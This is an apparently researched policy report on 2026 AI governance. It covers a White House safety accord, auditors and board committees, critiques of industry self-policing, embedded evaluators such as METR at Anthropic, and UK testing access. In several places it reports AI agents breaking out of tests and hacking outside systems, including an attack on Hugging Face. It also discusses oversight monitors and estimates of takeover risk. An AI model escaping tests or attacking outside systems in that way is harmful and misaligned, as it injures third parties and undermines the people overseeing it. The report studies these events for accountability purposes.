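The auditor reports the fault to the board's committee, and the committee should make sure someone fixes it. Beyond that, the accord leaves the decisions to the company. No rule defines what counts as a fix, so the directors could accept a new training run that removes the ability, or an instruction telling the model not to use it. The engineers may keep using the model in the meantime. The company may release the model on the planned date even if the fault remains, and continue working on the problem afterward.

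The company does not have to tell CAISI, the other signatories or the public. Government testing of the model under the August framework is voluntary. If the auditor thinks the directors are making a terrible mistake, it may have no lawful way to warn anyone, because auditors usually sign confidentiality agreements.

An auditor of a listed company has more power. If it finds a serious illegal act and the directors fail to deal with it, it must give them a formal report. The directors then have one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. If they do not, the auditor must send its report to the commission. One similar sentence in the accord would have given warnings a way to reach someone outside the company.

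State law does not clearly fill the gap. California's SB 53 does not count deception as a reportable incident when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, and an auditor would probably find this fault through such a test. The state might then learn of it only from the company's next regular summary of risks.

Ignoring the auditor could still be expensive. Several of the signatories are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail to monitor a critical risk or who knowingly ignore warnings about it. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A written audit report would be strong evidence that an AI company's directors knew of a danger. Federal regulators can also act against a company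 that deceives consumers by advertising audits it does not carry out. But shareholders usually sue after the damage is done, and federal enforcement depends on officials appointed by a president who wants the industry to regulate itself.

The accord might have helped most at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is harder to withhold information from a committee that hears directly from auditors than from one that hears only from the chief executive. But the committee's members must also be willing to overrule the chief executive, and they may not be. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

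### Acceptance of responsibility, or self-policing

The companies defend the accord on the grounds that they have accepted responsibility now, without waiting for a treaty or Congress. Sacks said on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and said it was meant to give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it a start. The signatories acknowledge in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

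One advantage of the accord is speed. Hours before the White House published it, a single senator blocked a bill that would have required safety plans and federal access to new models. Illinois will not require its first outside audits until 2028, so signatories that hired auditors at once would be more than a year ahead of the law. The accord's audits also have a better purpose than the Illinois ones, because they assess whether the controls work and not just whether the company has complied with the framework requirements.

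The reference to future laws is worth less because it has no date and does not commit the companies to support any particular bill. It does make it harder for them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable. But the accord also gives legislators who oppose regulation a reason to wait, as Anthropic's later training delay does.

Critics object that the companies are policing themselves. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), responded that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. That jibe does not prove much, because companies do sometimes keep expensive promises.

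A stronger version of the criticism concerns incentives. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus for its public share sale, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A director who holds back a major model during such a sale could cost shareholders billions of dollars, and the danger avoided might never have become visible. Altman said that day that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests executives know about the conflict, but OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

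The accord also places no limit on capabilities, training compute or the speed of development, so a company can comply with every layer and still train its next model as fast as it can.

### The promises of 2023

All the signatories except xAI had made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven companies that did so in July 2023, and Nvidia joined that September.

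The older document is more specific in several ways. In it, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make new models misbehave, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The accord is stronger on governance because it adds a committee of directors and regular checks on whether the controls work. It also covers models that break into other systems during training, which hardly anyone expected in 2023.

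In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so the companies could still be expected to honour their commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had joined by then on their public disclosures, and the average score was about half of the possible points. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not describe, but rivals have little reason to trust a promise that outsiders cannot check.

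### After the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how compulsory audits work. The force could coordinate federal agencies, but it would generally need a statute to inspect private companies or block their models.

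By early December, two of the signatories had publicly gone beyond the accord, Anthropic by delaying training and OpenAI by proposing common limits. Their public exchange over perplexity is also close to the joint work on standards the companies had promised. None of this shows whether the six have hired outside auditors or set up independent committees. They can do both in private, so without a published audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its word or done nothing.

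## The argument that powerful people are not being challenged

Like most of the promises before it, the White House accord has no penalties. Some critics think better drafting would not have helped. They argue that the people who run AI companies, and the officials who could restrain them, lose nothing by carrying on, and that too few others are willing to change that.

The argument has four steps, which different people have put forward:

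1. A few company heads and officials decide how fast AI advances. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).
2. Accidents and broken promises cost these people very little. Karpf comes close to saying this when he calls the leading companies "unencumbered". *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which scientists, campaigners and technology executives signed in November, complains that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
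3. Many of the people best placed to object depend on AI companies for jobs, money or access. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign among legislators, describes the pattern in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026).
4. Good proposals therefore fail because nobody in power feels pressed to adopt them. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, takes this view, as do several organisers of protests.

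None of these people necessarily accepts all four steps, and they disagree about what a challenge would look like.

### Three versions of the complaint

Karpf was replying to Amodei's September plan for pacing. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Anthropic's commercial ambitions come first, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that got in its way.

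Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei had pointed out that banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff. Karpf answers that the supervisors are there only because the law requires it, and that banks listen to them because they can be fined. He argues that an evaluator at Anthropic would do much the same work as colleagues whose pay starts at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that would sooner or later apply for a job at the company, and if the pay were equal, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

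He wants the government to do the supervising instead, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already act much more aggressively against AI companies. But government inspectors would face the same temptation to leave, because the main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. They would also answer to the current president, who praises the industry for policing itself.

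Alfour blames the AI safety community, which he thinks habitually finds respectable things to do instead of telling the public and legislators that AI could cause human extinction. He calls this habit the "Spectre" and says nobody directs it. An investor who worries about extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety team or a group that tests models, and a policy expert can join a think tank that avoids the subject. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour thinks that together they delayed the warning by ten years.

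Colleagues had told Alfour that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and ControlAI's success in recruiting British legislators suggests they were too pessimistic. Readers who replied to his essay doubted it shows much more than that. One looked up five of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found only one speaking about superintelligence, in a speech that relied on experiments by Apollo Research, the kind of group Alfour criticises. Another said that signing a statement takes much less conviction than passing a law that stops people from making a great deal of money.

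The head of CeSIA thinks the main obstacle is ignorance, because most of the people who organise AI summits or work at the European Commission have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. They hear mainly from companies. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

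About 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. If that continued, half of Congress would have done so by the autumn of 2027. But members can discuss a danger without supporting a law against it, and the head of CeSIA counts only about three who are fully engaged with the problem.

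These diagnoses call for different remedies. If officials don't understand the danger, briefings may be enough, and confrontation could make those briefings harder to get. If they do understand it and prefer to let the companies continue, more briefings will change little, and opponents will need votes, lawsuits or strikes.

### The statement against Anthropic

The most direct challenge to a single company came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised a statement against the company. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

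About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

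According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers make three charges in their announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They say that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages while warning everyone else about it, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic did drop the promise in February. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In 2024 the company asked for changes that weakened California's SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, complained that Anthropic had secretly circulated a draft law to members of Congress. But the company has also supported the Illinois safety act and giving the federal government power to block dangerous models.

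Anthropic had already answered similar accusations in September, when a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is weaker evidence than it was in 2023, because Anthropic's leaders now decide themselves whether the conditions for a delay apply.

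Amodei gave Calvin a more general defence. According to *Media Monitor*, he said Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds the most advanced AI responsibly raises the standard for the rest. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, since on this theory Anthropic has to be at the front to do any good. But it doesn't show whether the good outweighs the effect of adding another strong competitor to the race.

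Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face signed, although the agents that attacked his company in July belonged to OpenAI. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to correct what investors hear, but rivals may conclude that they will attract less criticism if they make no safety promises.

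The statement also makes no specific demand. It calls on people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but does not mention a law, a pause or a boycott. People who want to ban superintelligence could hardly have agreed on a demand with people who want it as soon as possible. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced its training delay, which Amodei attributed to security and alignment work.

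### What the incidents have cost

If company heads faced strong opposition, some of them should have lost money or their jobs over the incidents of 2026. By early December, no regulator was publicly known to have fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents, and the European Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions. Neither company appears to have dismissed a senior executive over them, and Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI.

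Investors and customers did not punish Anthropic for dropping its pledge either. Three months later, in May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. In July business customers were still paying premium prices, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The main losses either company is known to have suffered were ones it chose, such as the weeks of training it gave up afterwards.

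This evidence supports the second step, but it covers only a few months. Investigations take time, and the Commission's power to impose fines dates only from August. Hugging Face suffered limited damage and may prefer to keep good relations with OpenAI, whose models it also hosts. A mild response may also have been appropriate for an accident that injured nobody. Aviation regulators, for example, often protect people who report their own mistakes, because fear of punishment would stop the reports. But they can also ground an aircraft, and no American safety regulator can order an AI model out of service.

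The White House came closest to such a challenge in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. So officials can confront a powerful company within days if they think national security is at risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* presents this as Anthropic's own warnings being turned against it.

Anthropic has since told investors that its position on safety could hurt its business. In the prospectus for its share sale, it warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence that officials will retaliate. But it suggests that executives can expect political pressure whether they ask for restraint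 or resist it.

### Election spending by the AI industry

Politicians who want to restrain AI companies may face well-funded opposition at the next election. In 2025, investors and executives set up a political committee called Leading the Future. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The committee says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, so in practice it opposes strong state laws.

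Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores, a former computer engineer, ran for a U.S. House seat in Manhattan. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the group had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary by mid-June. That is well over twice what the average House winner spent on a whole campaign in 2022.

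Bores also had rich supporters. Political groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) and Strauss's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026) both reported the projected result.

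Groups supporting Bores outspent the industry groups opposing him, so his defeat does not show that industry money beat him. Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and voters had many other issues to consider. The industry's spending may matter more as a warning to other legislators. Bores said that it would deter them from regulating AI, and a state senator considering a similar bill now knows that the bill could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

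So far the deterrent has been far from complete. Illinois still passed its safety act, and New York kept the RAISE Act. AI companies' money also paid for both sides of the race, which weakens the idea that they form a single bloc. But the race supports the third step in another way, because one of the country's best-known advocates of AI regulation needed an AI company's money to compete.

### Who pays and employs the critics

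A small number of donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, and some of them have also invested in AI companies. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile account published by From the New World, names the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and the programmer Jaan Tallinn as the main funders of a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars behind it. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested. Moskovitz's foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

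Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If some of that money goes to AI safety, as seems likely, more organisations will have a financial interest in the company's share price.

Despite these ties, the same donors have also paid for opposition. The Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy and later organised the statement against Anthropic. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. So an organisation that depends on such donors can attack an AI company, though its managers may hesitate to.

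Employment gives companies more direct power over critics. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat after the press reported it. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements, without threatening employees' shares, and dropped them in 2024.

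Staff have been more outspoken since then. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Many more employees had already signed the July letter about pacing, but that took less courage than resigning because several of their bosses had signed it too.

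Critics can also censor themselves to keep their access to officials. According to the head of CeSIA, about ten civil-society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them privately took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but the final text named no risks, not even cyberattacks. The groups feared that officials who disagreed with the first risk listed would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then sent its own submission.

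All of this shows that dependence exists and sometimes affects what people say. It is much harder to tell how often, because a researcher at an evaluation group who does not talk about extinction may fear losing access or may think other risks are more urgent. Alfour treats nearly every such choice as avoidance, which makes his theory difficult to test, since he can count any reason a person gives for doing something else as another example of the Spectre.

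### How much pressure could achieve

The fourth step in the argument is that proposals fail for lack of pressure. The best evidence is that companies and governments have not adopted even some easy measures. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score to Anthropic, at 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 59%. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has said that a list of about 40 measures, none very hard, would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI, but that companies have little time or willingness to adopt them. His claim probably applies to systems of roughly human ability, and nobody has shown that the same measures would control superintelligence.

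His colleague Ryan Greenblatt has compared several scenarios to estimate what greater political will would achieve. In Plan D, which is close to the present, perhaps ten people inside each leading company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development. He first put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, but has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

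| | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's first estimate | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| Revised estimate | 45% | 19% | 58% |

Even by the revised figures, a determined effort by governments would more than halve the danger. Greenblatt thinks a near-ideal version of the plan would have roughly half the risk of the typical one, which suggests that much depends on how well governments carry it out.

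The numbers are one expert's judgement, and he cannot check them against a record because nobody has observed an AI takeover. His estimate of the risk under Plan A also nearly tripled in the revision. Because he compares whole scenarios, a campaigner cannot use his figures to work out how much one more law, protest or briefing would reduce the risk.

Some people hope that a frightening accident will create the resolve that is missing. Elmore has argued that an accident changes minds only if people already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. The head of CeSIA made a similar point early in the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

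Later events fit that view fairly well. Sanders, who had met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February, cited the attack in his August letter and introduced a ban in September. He already believed in the danger and knew what he wanted to propose. Most members of Congress did not, and by December Congress had passed nothing. However, Sanders had also opposed large corporations for decades, so this one case cannot show whether preparation or ideology led him to act.

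Other campaigners want a mass movement. Some of them note that three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047 even though it was fairly moderate. If companies fight even modest rules, they argue, advocates gain nothing by asking for less than they want. But the next bill, SB 53, required less and became law, so advocates did gain something by compromising, mostly disclosure requirements.

The movement is still small. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, an organiser for the group Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw larger crowds. He thinks these worries and the fear of extinction both arise because a few billionaires can do as they please.

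Anton Leicht, a policy commentator, thinks a movement like this would lose its purpose. A coalition that takes up everyone's complaints would probably drop the risk of extinction first, because the public ranks it last among its worries about AI. Leicht considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the safety community's best assets, and thinks a clumsy movement could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that people who do not organise will have no say in the laws.

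Violence is a more immediate danger to any such movement. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can still use it against peaceful campaigners, who are not responsible for it.

### Other explanations

Leaders may also resist a slowdown for reasons that more pressure would not remove. Trump and Cruz both cite competition with China. If they are right that China would take the lead, even a president under heavy public pressure would have grounds to refuse a unilateral pause. But competition does not explain why Congress has not required audits or prompt reporting of incidents, which would hardly slow American companies down, or why Trump rejected working with China on safety. Competition is a good reason to be careful about a pause, but politicians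 have also used it to justify rejecting much milder measures.

Reasonable people also doubt the danger. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer and that its predictions of doom are impossible to test. They have a commercial interest in this view, but their complaint about testing is fair for predictions that nobody could check until it was too late. The July attack was a partial test, since agents did break out and attack strangers' computers, but it did not show that more capable agents would try to disempower humanity.

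Specialists disagree about the size of the danger too. In February 2026, 59 leaders in the field agreed to have their survey answers published. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They chose to work on such risks, so their estimates are weak evidence of what other experts believe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty laws would lock in bad rules. A legislator who agrees with him may vote against a bill without being afraid of anyone.

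The economy's dependence on AI investment gives officials another reason to be cautious about stopping AI. So much of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI that a sudden halt would reduce pensions and tax revenue within weeks, while nobody would see any catastrophe it prevented. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has a privileged position in politics because governments need companies to invest, and so avoid frightening them even when nobody lobbies. If Lindblom was right, replacing the heads of the AI companies would change very little, because their successors would control the same investment.

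Ben Landau-Taylor argues in the magazine Palladium that the people warning about powerful AI helped start the race to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders through an event held by the organisation that later became MIRI. Fears about superintelligence also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects the warnings to affect governments in the same way, because an official who becomes convinced that AI will decide humanity's future will want to build it for the military before anyone else does.

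Trump's determination to win the race fits this prediction. But even without the warnings, he would probably have wanted America to dominate such a profitable industry, and Google was developing the underlying technology for translation and search. Landau-Taylor also sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon. Readers criticised him for neglecting the value of extra time for safety research. The warnings probably brought the race forward, but nobody can say by how much.

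If he is even partly right, campaigners have to consider what alarmed people will do. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because the people they alarm may then start new AI companies. This is a bigger problem for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which proposes no policy, than for ControlAI, which asks legislators to support binding rules.

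### Cooperation with the companies

People who work with AI companies say that cooperation has achieved more than confrontation. Wijk and his colleagues could write the fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access. Anthropic agreed to embedded evaluators without a law requiring it. The Illinois act passed easily with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, while SB 1047, which several large developers opposed, was vetoed. Neither the protests nor the Sanders–Casar bill has yet stopped a training run.

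The comparison favours cooperation partly because it is based on the number of agreements rather than their contents. SB 1047 would have let a court order a developer to stop, but none of the laws that companies later supported gives a state that power. A company can also withdraw its cooperation, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

Companies have often cooperated because of outside pressure. OpenAI changed its exit papers after bad publicity, and it invited the investigators in after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, but these did not satisfy the office, and it had to send formal requests that the companies could not refuse without risking a fine.

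## Proposals for inspectors and regulators

A company that cooperates voluntarily with outsiders can stop cooperating at any time. In 2026, company heads and legislators proposed several institutions that would monitor frontier developers more permanently. The proposals differ in who appoints the inspectors, what they may see, and whether anyone can block a model.

### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. At the largest American banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency, work on the premises all year. The agency chooses the examiners, and the banks fund them through compulsory fees. Examiners can read internal records and question staff. If they find something wrong, the agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop. The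 examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them.

Bank regulators can limit a company's growth. After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve in February 2018 barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its management. The limit lasted more than seven years, while the bank kept serving customers. A pacing rule for an AI company could work similarly.

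But examiners had been inside Wells Fargo throughout the scandal. By early 2010 they knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints over sales practices but did not follow them up properly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the number at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

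### Who has begun work, and who pays

Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI promised outside review in the White House accord, but the company decides how much access reviewers get. Outside researchers given deep access to OpenAI in 2026 found gaps in its monitoring, which OpenAI then expanded.

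On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that they have desks and equipment from Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face.

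Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The company's arrangement with Accenture tests that rule. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the firm but believes pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, including Claude, so it would lose business if customers came to distrust the model. American rules forbid an accounting firm from having a close business relationship with a listed company it audits, but no such rule exists for AI.

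Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year in pay, equipment and computing (an invented figure), $1 billion would support 400 evaluators for five years. This money could relieve the shortage of evaluators, but most of it would come from companies with a stake in the results.

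METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that this free use is worth a lot of money and that METR has received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

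These ties would disqualify many financial auditors, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### What METR may publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove non-public information from the published text. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed material and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

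The first results under these terms appeared on 5 November, within three weeks of the announcement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also publicly questioned its host's judgement, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

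METR published a second study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Readers can check much less of this one. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers go faster. METR described the missing evidence as well as it could. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so other experts might have read it differently.

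Anthropic's reason is good, because publishing a faster way to do AI research would speed up the race. But the same reason applies to almost any detailed evidence about recursive self-improvement, the subject that matters most for pacing. Under the present terms, the public has to trust METR, but a government agency or a second group of evaluators could read the full text in confidence, as bank regulators share examination reports with one another.

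### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, also depends on developers' goodwill. Developers have usually let it test their models before release, but no law requires them to.

On 4 August 2026 the institute reported on a hacking test that required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

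Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give it to the institute first, despite giving access to similar American organisations. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

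When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official saying the government asked because "they're American companies". The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Anthropic's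 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A British official confirmed the request, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model.

The American request is a better explanation than Anthropic avoiding an inspector that had just embarrassed it, because the request also applied to OpenAI. It is unclear from the reports, though, whether Washington made the request before Mythos 5.1 came out. Anthropic and the institute also published companion studies of the August incident on 23 October, so they were still cooperating.

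By then the restriction had apparently ended. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute could not insist on access at any point during those six weeks. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as the European Commission can already demand access to models sold in the EU.

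### A regulator modelled on aviation

In June, before the summer's incidents, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Amodei thought the hacking skills of the company's Mythos models had made the danger of cyberattacks clear, and that biological risks might soon become clear too.

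Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models' parameters from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

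Aviation is an attractive model because flying has become very safe. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. The FAA approves each design before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, so every manufacturer can learn from them. But AI evaluators have no equivalent of the well-tested physics that aircraft engineers and reactor designers work from.

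### One model from training to decision

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100 chips, and Congress has set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, as in the state laws. (Amodei's essay gives no figure.) At the speed assumed in earlier examples, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The model passes the threshold after 29 days and must undergo testing, but the company can keep training it.

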